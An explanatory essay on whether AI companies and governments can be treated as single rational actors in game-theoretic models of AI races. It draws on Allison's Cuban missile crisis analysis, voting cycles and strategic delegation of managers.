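# Firms and states as single rational actors in models of AI competition

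## What the single-actor assumption says and where AI race models use it

A unitary rational actor is a firm or state that an analyst treats as a single decision-maker with consistent preferences, who picks the best option available. This old assumption usually goes unremarked, as when economists write that a company maximises its profit or newspapers report that Beijing has decided something. Most AI race models also start from it. These are formal models in which rivals trade speed against safety while competing to build powerful AI first. A player in such a model may stand for a company or a whole country. It can race, meaning develop at full speed, or pace, meaning hold back so that safety work can keep up.

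The single-actor assumption deliberately simplifies a company or a state into one player with one goal. In reality, a company has a board, founders, investors and employees, and a state has ministries, a legislature and governments that change over time. Modellers leave these people out because they can usually solve a game between two players with one goal each, but usually cannot solve a game among everyone who matters in Washington and Beijing. It is less clear how this omission affects the results. A divided company might race where a single owner would have held back, hold back where the owner would have raced, or do exactly what the owner would have done.

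### Three claims in one assumption

Allison (1968), a critic of the single-actor assumption, described it in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He took it to be part of the standard way of explaining foreign policy, which assumes that a nation has one set of goals, one list of alternatives and one estimate of the consequences of each alternative. Allison treats the set of goals as equivalent to a single utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the nation prefers. He also notes that economists describe the entrepreneur in the same way, so the description fits firms as well as states.

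The assumption bundles together three claims, and a firm or state can satisfy some of them without the others.

One part of the single-actor assumption is shared preferences, meaning that the player ranks the possible outcomes in a single consistent order. A group may have no such order even if each of its members does. Suppose three directors of an AI company must choose between racing, pacing and stopping. The first prefers racing, then pacing, then stopping. The second prefers pacing, then stopping, then racing. The third prefers stopping, then racing, then pacing, because they think a company that carries on at all needs to win. A majority then prefers racing to pacing, pacing to stopping, and stopping to racing. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, and what the board does may depend on who sets the order of the votes.

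The assumption also holds that whatever the player decides is carried out faithfully. In Allison's account of the standard view, the sum of what a government's representatives do about a problem counts as the nation's chosen solution. If a president orders a halt and the agencies carry out only half of it, an analyst who takes this view concludes that the nation chose a partial halt.

The remaining claim is that goals are stable over time. Allison quotes Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations, who praised the rational model for showing American, British or Russian policy as continuous regardless of "the different motives, preferences, and intellectual and moral qualities of successive statesmen". An election can change a democracy's goals even if its cabinet agrees and its officials obey orders. A dictator's aims may stay fixed, but the state still doesn't act as a single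 actor if the army disobeys him. Allison proposed two replacements for the rational model, one based on organisations' routines and the other on bargaining among officials.

### Teams and firms as players

The later literature starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

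The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the teams' hostility. But with n teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they choose full safety.

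In this example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader cuts safety just enough that it isn't worthwhile for the runner-up to skimp on safety and overtake, and it cuts more the closer the runner-up is.

The model describes a team only by its capability, safety level and enmity. It therefore leaves out differences in how much team members hate a rival, and the possibility that one of them quietly skips a precaution. The model also doesn't specify what a team is. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between "nations and groups", so a team could be either a laboratory or a country.

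Later models are more specific about who is competing and for what. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the players are firms trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

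A firm may race for a prize that it expects to be worse than nothing because a catastrophe would hit it just as hard if it dropped out, according to an account of the model from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. If others are racing, the firm may as well try to win. The account offers this as an explanation of why company leaders warn in public about the dangers of advanced AI while spending billions on it.

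In the model, a player with one utility function both issues warnings and orders more chips. This is a fairly strong point in favour of the single-actor assumption, because it means that this behaviour alone is not evidence of a divided company. Perhaps some companies are divided, with safety researchers writing the statements and the commercial side writing the budget. Another of the model's results depends more heavily on the assumption. A firm that could credibly commit to a slower and safer course would lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. Such a commitment is useful to a rival only if the people who run the firm next year will keep it.

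*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that never falls, and may rise, as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β, which is smaller, measures how much the rival's progress hurts it. Each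 firm maximises its total discounted profit.

Whether the firms race depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. If both firms race instead of pacing along the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below that figure, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold is not. If a firm's rival will race regardless, racing raises the firm's profit growth by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because the firm suffers the damage from the rival's progress either way. When the effective hazard is above this second figure, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not. Between the two figures, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects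 the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead is at the safety threshold, and its rival will race whatever the leader does. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. It therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5 per cent. Because the gain is so small, slight differences in what the decision-maker cares about could change the decision. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted any of the loss to everyone else. A founder who counts that loss might choose differently from an investor in the same firm who does not.

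### States as players

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, but they say in a footnote that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The mathematics easily allows this if profit is read as national advantage and the discount rate as a country's patience. However, the three claims then have to hold for a much larger and less unified group of people, and it is far from obvious that a country has a discount rate in the way a company with shareholders might.

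*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing gives a safety level of 1, while racing gives 0.85, meaning a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The state with the capability lead is more likely to win, and racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence weakens both effects.

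Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, the cost of uncontrolled AI measured against the value of a safe win. A state with safety level s, facing a rival with safety level s′, therefore expects

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

For a state that races and wins, the first bracket is 0.70 when C is 1 and 0.10 when C is 5. The worst outcome Armstrong and his co-authors allowed was a disaster worth 0. Roussel and his co-authors let C exceed 1, so winning may not be worth the risk.

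They find four possible situations, with boundaries that depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty. When C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When C is low, both race, especially if their capabilities are nearly equal. In the third situation, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable and the outcome depends on trust, much like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh. In the fourth, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to catch up.

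The model's conclusions depend heavily on C, so it matters whose estimate C is. To argue that C is rising, Roussel and his co-authors cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. These sources record the views of very different people, but the model represents them with a single number, the same for both states, and has no rule for whose view counts when the public and the president disagree. Roussel and his co-authors write that "we treat nations themselves as rational actors", and they list "nested games" among the model's limitations. These are contests inside each country, such as the American parties' competition for the presidency every four years, which may favour short-term decisions that contradict the nation's long-term interest.

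A model from the research organisation RAND goes further by treating companies as instruments of the state. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that each government sets national priorities and its companies follow them. This is a strong assumption, because it requires private businesses to carry out the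 government's priorities faithfully.

There are still reasons to treat the state as the player. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could show rivals that it is holding back, acknowledges that American companies currently have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI. It focuses on the government because the government may buy strategically important capabilities from those companies and may become more closely tied to them. The paper cites military awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These awards are evidence that the government is a customer, but they fall well short of showing that it sets the pace of development.

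### The principal-agent problem

The principal-agent problem, as economists call it, makes faithful execution difficult. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose goals or information differ. For example, a builder wants to finish early, and the homeowner who hired him cannot see behind the plaster. Inspecting the work and holding back part of the payment help, but both have drawbacks and neither removes the problem entirely.

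AI companies and governments contain long chains of delegation. Shareholders rely on a board, the board on a chief executive, and the chief executive on research teams who know far more than any of them about what the newest system can do. A president relies on agencies, and the agencies rely on companies. Allison concluded that government leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organisations do. The race models mostly leave out what leaders don't know about their own organisations and include other kinds of ignorance. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows its own capability exactly but sees its rival's progress only after a delay, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

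Treating each team as a single actor can lead to the wrong remedy, as a small change to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors shows. When two teams have an enmity of 0.5, their leaders choose complete safety and the model predicts no chance of disaster. But if researchers with bonuses tied to the release date skip a tenth of the checks, actual safety is 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. An outsider who sees only the 0.9, and who assumes that each team is a single actor, will use the formula s = μ/(en) to conclude that enmity is about 0.56, and will recommend building trust between the teams. That would not reduce the risk, because the leaders have already chosen full safety, but auditing the checks might reduce it a lot. Agents can also be more cautious than their leaders, as when engineers delay a launch that the chief executive wants.

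### A test for particular cases

The single-actor assumption is adequate in a given case if a one-player model with suitably chosen preferences would have predicted the same behaviour. Internal disagreement alone is not a reason to reject it, because people inside a company or a government nearly always disagree. If a board quarrels for a month and the company then develops at the speed a profit-maximising owner would have picked, the quarrel did not affect the race, and a modeller can ignore it.

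The "suitably chosen" preferences have to be inferred from something other than the act they explain, such as the company's earlier conduct or legal duties, and they have to stay the same from one decision to the next. Otherwise the test is trivial, because some goal will fit any single act, as extra enmity does in the example of the skipped checks. Allison observed that analysts who use the standard model tend to reason backwards in this way, assuming that if a nation performed an action, it must have had a goal that the action served.

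Allison compares the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen, sees only the moves, and naturally assumes that each side has one player. The viewer may need several games before the pattern suggests otherwise. For AI companies and governments, the best test of the assumption is probably a change of leadership while the outside situation stays the same. Suppose a company drops a promise to pace its development just after new investors gain control, while its rivals, the technology and the danger are the same as the month before. A single-actor model predicts no change of speed. A modeller can fit the change by giving the company new preferences from that date, but if every change of personnel requires another such adjustment, the personnel explain the company's behaviour better than the single-actor assumption does. In other cases the leadership changes completely and the company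 continues at the same speed, which counts in favour of the single-actor model.

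## The Cuban missile crisis and the dispute over who decides for a state

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about a dozen officials and advisers as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExCom. Six days after he learned of the missiles, he announced a naval blockade of the island, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. This should be an easy case for the single-actor assumption, because the danger was extreme, few people took part, and the president gave it most of his time. Allison chose it partly for that reason, since an assumption that fails here would probably fail in more ordinary cases.

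### Three explanations of one crisis

Allison's rational-actor explanation is strongest on why the Soviet government put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet government sent intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones, although the intermediate-range missiles cost more and were easier to spot. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so analysts whom Allison cites concluded that the Soviet government wanted to reduce America's lead in nuclear weapons. That single goal explains the whole mix of missiles, which is harder to explain by routines or quarrels in Moscow.

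Allison's second explanation is organisational routine, the idea that large organisations mostly apply procedures they already have. This could explain why Soviet forces shipped the missiles in secret but then built the launch sites in their usual recognisable pattern, and camouflaged them only after American planes had found them. A single planner who cared about secrecy would be unlikely to do this, but construction units following their normal procedure might.

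The remaining explanation is bureaucratic politics, the view that policy results from bargaining among officials with different posts, interests and powers. Allison applied it to a delay in discovering the missiles. On 4 October the committee that directed American spy flights decided to send a U-2 plane over western Cuba, but no flight succeeded until 14 October. Allison attributed the delay to a fight between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force over who would control the flights. He thought the timing mattered a great deal, because discovery three weeks earlier would have given Kennedy more time to consider alternatives, and by two weeks later the Soviet shipments would have been complete, making a blockade irrelevant.

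### What changed in the 1999 edition

Allison developed these explanations in a 1971 book, when much of the evidence was still secret. Kennedy had taped many of the meetings, and Philip Zelikow, a historian who had helped transcribe the tapes, co-wrote the second edition with Allison. *Essence of Decision* (1999) kept all three explanations and renamed the one based on routine "Organizational Behavior". Hoyt (2000) wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* that the concepts had changed very little and that most of the new material concerned the history of the crisis.

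The tapes confirmed Allison's 1971 guess that Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, probably using his brother Robert as the go-between. Soviet records did not support his guess about which advisers sat with Khrushchev. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition of Allison's book neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the old edition's conceptual problems. If anything, the secret deal supports the single-actor view, because Kennedy handled a very sensitive concession through his brother rather than through the agencies.

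### The president's power to choose and overrule

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972), the best-known early objection to Allison, argued that a president's officials are not independent players. The president appoints the heads of the large agencies, decides who has access to him, influences their budgets and can dismiss them, so their goals depend partly on his. Krasner also warned that if nobody can control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish a president for what it does, which is a reason to hope that presidents are in control but not evidence that they are.

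The ExCom's history is better evidence. Kennedy rejected inaction and a purely diplomatic response from the outset. Hoyt points out that Kennedy was away campaigning in Connecticut on 17 October, at the height of the ExCom's debate, and that he arrived the following evening already in favour of a blockade. Two days later he chose to pair it with an ultimatum instead of an offer to negotiate. On 27 October, after a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, he overrode the ExCom's decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site.

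Hoyt proposes that bureaucratic politics can explain a decision only if a group makes it, no member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. The ExCom's members disagreed, but Kennedy could settle the matter alone, and he did. The crisis was therefore a poor case for showing how officials bargain.

Krasner also argues that the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, Allison's best example, accounts for only five of the ten days between the decision to fly and the discovery of the missiles. A U-2 set out on 9 October but its engine failed, and bad weather then delayed the next attempt. The committee had restricted flights over western Cuba since 10 September, but for reasons of national interest. New Soviet anti-aircraft missiles had made the flights more dangerous, and an international outcry over a lost plane might have ended them.

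The choice of a blockade over an air strike is harder to assess. Kennedy initially leaned towards a strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force's existing plan was for about 500 sorties in support of an invasion, although there were only about 40 known missile sites. The Air Force had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all. In the week after Kennedy decided, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Kennedy made the decision himself, but the Air Force's mistake shaped his beliefs about a limited strike.

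Krasner replies that Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade. He did not want people to compare the United States to Japan at Pearl Harbor, he could still order a strike if the blockade failed, and the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had taught him to distrust military estimates. These reasons make it plausible that he would have chosen the blockade anyway, though nobody can be sure. A model with Kennedy as the only player could predict his choice if the modeller gave him the beliefs he actually had.

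Krasner concedes much more about how the government carried out Kennedy's decisions. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500, to give Khrushchev time to think, and Allison suggests that the ships did not move as ordered. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew it had made contact with them. Kennedy reportedly remarked, "There is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word," after a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis.

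The United States thus came fairly close to having one set of preferences in October 1962, but it did not carry them out faithfully. Any of these incidents could have provoked a Soviet response that Kennedy was trying to avoid. A one-player model would have predicted the blockade but underestimated the risk of war.

### A richer rational actor

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison's comparison was unfair because he used the weakest possible version of the rational-actor model. They sort models of policymaking into twelve types, based on whether there is one decision-maker, several with the same goals, or several with conflicting goals, whether these people are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. Allison's rational actor is a single, perfectly rational decision-maker with complete information. His other two models are so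 loosely specified that both could describe imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals and incomplete information.

Allison changed several assumptions at once. So if his rational actor model fails to predict what a government did, the government may have been divided or just badly informed. Even a dictator with obedient officials can be wrong about what the other side is building.

A rational actor can also have several goals. The Soviet government may have wanted to improve the nuclear balance, defend Cuba and embarrass the United States. A utility function can weigh these goals against one another and include patience and attitudes to risk. Bendor and Hammond think the most serious omission is the other side's response, since the basic reason for treating states as single actors is to make their reactions to each other easier to study.

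They illustrate this with a small game. The United States chooses between intensive and casual inspection of Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Intensive inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, because inspection is costly. Casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one side always wants to change its own. In equilibrium each side has to act unpredictably. If q is the chance that the Soviet Union installs missiles, the United States is indifferent between its two options when

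q − (1 − q) = −q + 2(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.6.

Two perfectly unified states would therefore behave erratically in this game. An analyst who saw the Soviet Union install missiles on some occasions and hold back on others might wrongly suspect a struggle in Moscow. A richer model also gives the analyst more freedom to choose which goals to attribute to a state after the event. Bendor and Hammond show that Allison had not refuted the single-actor assumption, but they do not show that it is correct.

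Bendor and Hammond have the opposite complaint about Allison's bargaining model, which includes so many influences, down to officials' personalities and personal debts, that it yields almost no definite predictions. It also lacks a good account of why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They find two main reasons in the older literature. An official may have allies in Congress who can hurt the president, or may know something the president does not. An official with such knowledge will probably not bargain openly, because that would alert the president that something is wrong. Leaving an option out of a briefing would be more effective.

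Organisation can also help a state pursue its goals. When the US Navy was developing the Polaris missile, several teams worked independently on the same key component. If each of three teams has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Allison stressed how routines hinder leaders, but Bendor and Hammond note that Kennedy could not have run a blockade if his forces had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

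### Whether an official's post predicts his view

Allison's bargaining model makes one fairly definite claim, that officials' positions depend on the posts they hold. If this were true, a modeller could infer a government's internal preferences from its organisation chart. The evidence from the ExCom fits this poorly. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, took a much more pacific position than his generals, while former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who held no post at all, argued for an air strike. Krasner adds that during debates on Vietnam in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense favoured diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military.

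Allison accepted that personal, domestic and national interests also matter, and in the second edition he and Zelikow claimed only that an official's post "strongly influenced" the official's view. Hoyt reports that the political scientist David Welch objected in 1992 that, with so many influences, nobody can predict when the post will outweigh the others. The claim may well be true, but it is too flexible to be much help in building a model.

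Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, looked for the effect of bureaucratic politics in a case where it should have been strong. Aviators, submariners and surface ship officers compete within the US Navy for money and promotion, and the chief of naval operations, who comes from one of these groups, has great influence over what the Navy buys. Rhodes compared the share of the procurement budget that went to aircraft in fiscal years 1956 to 1988, allowing for wars and long-term trends. Having an aviator or a submariner in charge made no statistically significant difference.

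Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' excessive spending on aviation. Rhodes found that aircraft received 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under his three predecessors, a difference well within normal variation. The share under his immediate predecessor was lower, at 31.6 per cent. Rhodes concludes that shared ideas about a navy's purpose explain the changes better than the interests of its branches do.

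This is good evidence against the strong version of the proposition, though it covers only one service and 33 budgets, which may be too few to reveal a small effect. It also covers what the Navy bought, not what its chiefs wanted, so an aviator might have argued for aircraft every year and lost. But purchases matter more than arguments to someone modelling an AI race. Welch, whom Rhodes quotes, took bureaucratic politics to mean that officials' games lead a state away from the course a single rational actor would have chosen, and the Navy's budgets show no sign of that.

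### When a group behaves like one actor

These disputes do not settle what would justify treating a divided government as one player. The simplest case is a leader who decides alone, as Kennedy did on the blockade. The government's preferences are then the leader's, as long as the same person stays in charge and subordinates carry out the orders.

A group can also behave like one person if its members disagree along a single scale. Suppose three officials vote on how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Their ideal speeds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and each prefers speeds closer to their own ideal. The middle official's 0.5 beats any faster speed because the cautious official also votes for it, and it beats any slower speed because the hasty official does. A majority agrees with the middle official in every vote between two speeds, so a modeller can replace the group with that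 official, whom political scientists call the median voter. The group's choice stays at 0.5 if the hasty official comes to want full speed, but it rises to 0.8 if someone who wants 0.8 replaces the middle official.

This fails when the officials' rankings do not fit on one scale. For example, three hypothetical agencies might have to choose between racing, negotiating with the rival, and pausing alone.

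- Agency 1 ranks race first, then negotiate, then pause alone.
- Agency 2 ranks negotiate first, then pause alone, then race.
- Agency 3 ranks pause alone first, then race, then negotiate.

Majority voting produces a cycle, as it does with the three directors of the AI company. Racing beats negotiating, negotiating beats pausing alone, and pausing alone beats racing, each by two votes to one.

The problem comes from agency 3, which ranks the compromise, negotiate, last, perhaps because it expects the rival to cheat on any deal. If it ranked negotiate above race, negotiate would beat both alternatives and the government would behave exactly like agency 2.

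If the agencies first choose between race and negotiate, race wins and then loses to pause alone. In each of the three possible orders, the option that enters last wins. Agencies can change this by thinking ahead. In the first order, agency 1 can see that if race wins the first round, it will lose to pause alone, agency 1's worst outcome. Agency 1 therefore votes for negotiate, which goes on to win. Even if all three agencies think ahead like this, each order still produces a different winner.

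An agency's structure can have a similar effect without any formal vote. Bendor and Hammond argue that it determines who compares which options and in what order, and so can affect which policy its leaders choose.

The cycle also leads to behaviour that no single rational actor would show. Suppose again that the agencies vote sincerely and their first vote is between racing and negotiating, so the government ends up pausing alone. If a chip shortage then makes racing impossible, the agencies choose between negotiating and pausing alone, and negotiating wins. The government has changed its choice because it lost an option it wasn't going to take. A rival that models the government as one player would probably look for a change in its goals, although there hasn't been one.

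Bargaining can restore consistency even among these three agencies. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1988 that a state with bureaucratic politics can be represented as a unitary actor. This could work, for example, if each agency's scores reflect how strongly it prefers each option, and the agencies always settle on the option with the highest total after weighting each agency's scores by its influence. With the scores below and equal weights, the government prefers to negotiate.

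| | Race | Negotiate | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agency 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agency 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Total if agency 1 counts double | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

These totals are a utility function, so if a government bargains in this way, its preferences never cycle. The modeller doesn't need to know who argued for what. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, describe a similar trade-off in research on public agencies. Treating an agency as a unified whole can greatly help researchers understand its overall performance, but it hides the agency's internal conflicts.

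The hidden conflicts matter if the weights change. Suppose agency 1 is the defence ministry, and its influence doubles whenever the rival announces a more powerful AI system. The government then switches from negotiating to racing, although no official has changed their mind. A modeller could build this response into the preferences of a single player, but would first have to know that the rival's announcements change who has influence inside the government.

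## Owners who appoint aggressive or cautious managers

An owner can also give influence inside a firm or a government to someone whose goals differ from the owner's, in order to change how rivals behave. Economists call this strategic delegation. The owner makes the appointment because of the difference in goals, which is a disadvantage to the owner in the principal-agent problem.

Thomas Schelling described the idea in 1960, with the example of "the conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". An enemy who doubts that a government would carry out a threat may believe that such a commander would. Vickers applied this to business in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985). Firm B has a monopoly, and firm A is deciding whether to enter its market. Entry is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating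 it than by fighting, so A enters. But if B's owners have already appointed a manager who would rather fight than share the market, A stays out, and B earns more than if its owners had made the decision themselves.

### Why competition over quantity rewards aggression

Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) model this as a two-stage game. First, owners who care only about profit set their managers' incentives. Then the managers compete, knowing each other's incentives. In Fershtman and Judd's version, a manager's reward depends on a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. Costs don't reduce revenue, so a manager paid partly on revenue acts as if each unit cost less to make than it does, and produces more.

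Suppose two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls by 1 for every unit that either firm sells, and at zero output it exceeds the cost of a unit by 12. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1's most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2, so it produces half a unit less for every extra unit firm 2 produces. The outputs are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other does best by producing less. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16.

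Now suppose that firm 1's owner rewards sales just enough for the manager to act as if each unit cost 3 less than it does, while firm 2's manager still maximises profit. Firm 1 produces 6 units and earns 18, while firm 2 produces 3 and earns 9. Firm 1 earns as much as it would if it chose its output first and firm 2 then responded. It gains only because firm 2 cuts its output from 4 units to 3. If firm 2 had kept producing 4, firm 1 would have earned 12 from its 6 units, less than when both managers maximised profit.

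When both owners reward sales, each wants a manager who acts as if a unit costs 2.4 less to make than it does. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52. If one owner went back to rewarding profit alone while the other still rewarded sales, the first owner's firm would earn only 10.24. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, though their customers benefit from the lower price. An analyst who modelled each firm as its profit-maximising owner would predict an output of 4 units each and underestimate how hard the firms compete.

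The analyst could fix this by giving each firm a preference for sales, but that preference would depend on the number of rivals. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so its owner wants the manager to maximise profit. With ten firms in the example above, the imaginary discount on each unit falls from 2.4 to about 1.1, and Fershtman and Judd prove that it disappears as the number of firms grows. The analyst would therefore have to adjust the firms' preferences whenever a firm entered or left the market.

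Managers also need some discretion for an owner to gain by appointing an aggressive one. If firm 2's owner can order its manager to produce 4 units whatever happens, firm 1 gains nothing from an aggressive manager, because firm 2 will not cut its output. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners are unsure about demand or costs when they write the contracts, so they want a manager who can respond to events. But if the uncertainty is about costs that vary independently between the firms, owners distort incentives less, because they can't tell how much distortion is best.

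Some companies have paid managers in roughly this way. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told shareholders in 2004 that executives' pay depended partly on market share. In Ritz's model, such pay also leads to a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one than sales-based pay, because it makes managers less likely to give way to a rival. Ritz calls the evidence suggestive but selective. The four boards may have cared about market share for different reasons.

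### Why competition over price rewards restraint

The result reverses if firms choose prices. Suppose two firms sell slightly different products, and a firm whose price is m above its unit cost sells 33 − 2m + m′ units, where m′ is its rival's margin. Its most profitable margin is (33 + m′)/4. The margins are therefore strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its margin, the other wants to raise its own.

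If both managers maximise profit, each sets a margin of 11 and earns 242. An owner can do better by appointing a manager who charges more, because the rival will then raise its price too. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners do this by penalising managers for sales. If both owners do it, margins rise to 12 and each firm's profit rises to 252, compared with about 272 under a cartel. An owner who does it alone still gains, earning about 243, but the rival gains more, earning about 251. Sklivas also found that delegation moves firms towards perfect competition when they choose quantities and towards collusion when they choose prices.

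The owners want the same thing in both games, and only the rival's response is different. Whether a more aggressive chief executive would help an AI company's owners therefore depends on how its rivals would react. The same is true if the owner is a government and the managers are its country's firms. Fershtman and Judd cite work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer on governments that use trade policy to change how foreign firms behave. A government that subsidised its AI companies' chips for this reason would need foreign companies to respond by doing less, and if they did more instead, the subsidy would speed up both sides.

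### Contests and research races

An AI race is probably closer to a contest than to a market for identical goods, because companies spend the money first and the rewards depend on who gets ahead. *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2002) studies firms that divide a market of fixed size in proportion to their spending, as rival advertisers might. With two firms, both owners tell their managers to maximise profit. When two equal firms have settled on their spending, a small increase by one doesn't change how much the other wants to spend, so an owner gains nothing by appointing a more aggressive or cautious manager.

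With three or more firms, extra spending by one makes the others want to spend less, and every owner appoints an aggressive manager. If three firms compete for a market worth 90, delegation raises each firm's spending from 20 to 24 and cuts its profit from 10 to 6. So delegation might distort a race among three firms even if it would not distort a race between two.

The model also has more extreme equilibria, in which one owner rewards its manager for sales alone. That manager treats spending as free and spends so much that every other firm drops out. With two firms and the same market of 90, the aggressive firm spends 60 and earns 30, more than the 22.5 it would earn in an equal contest. This outcome requires the other firm to believe that the manager would spend that much. Kräkel and Sliwka think the symmetric outcome is more plausible when firms start out alike.

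In a contest model by Karl Wärneryd, the manager is paid only for winning, and both owners gain from delegating. A manager who gets only part of the prize has less reason to spend on winning it, so both sides spend less. Delegation can therefore make a contest more or less intense, depending on what the manager is paid for.

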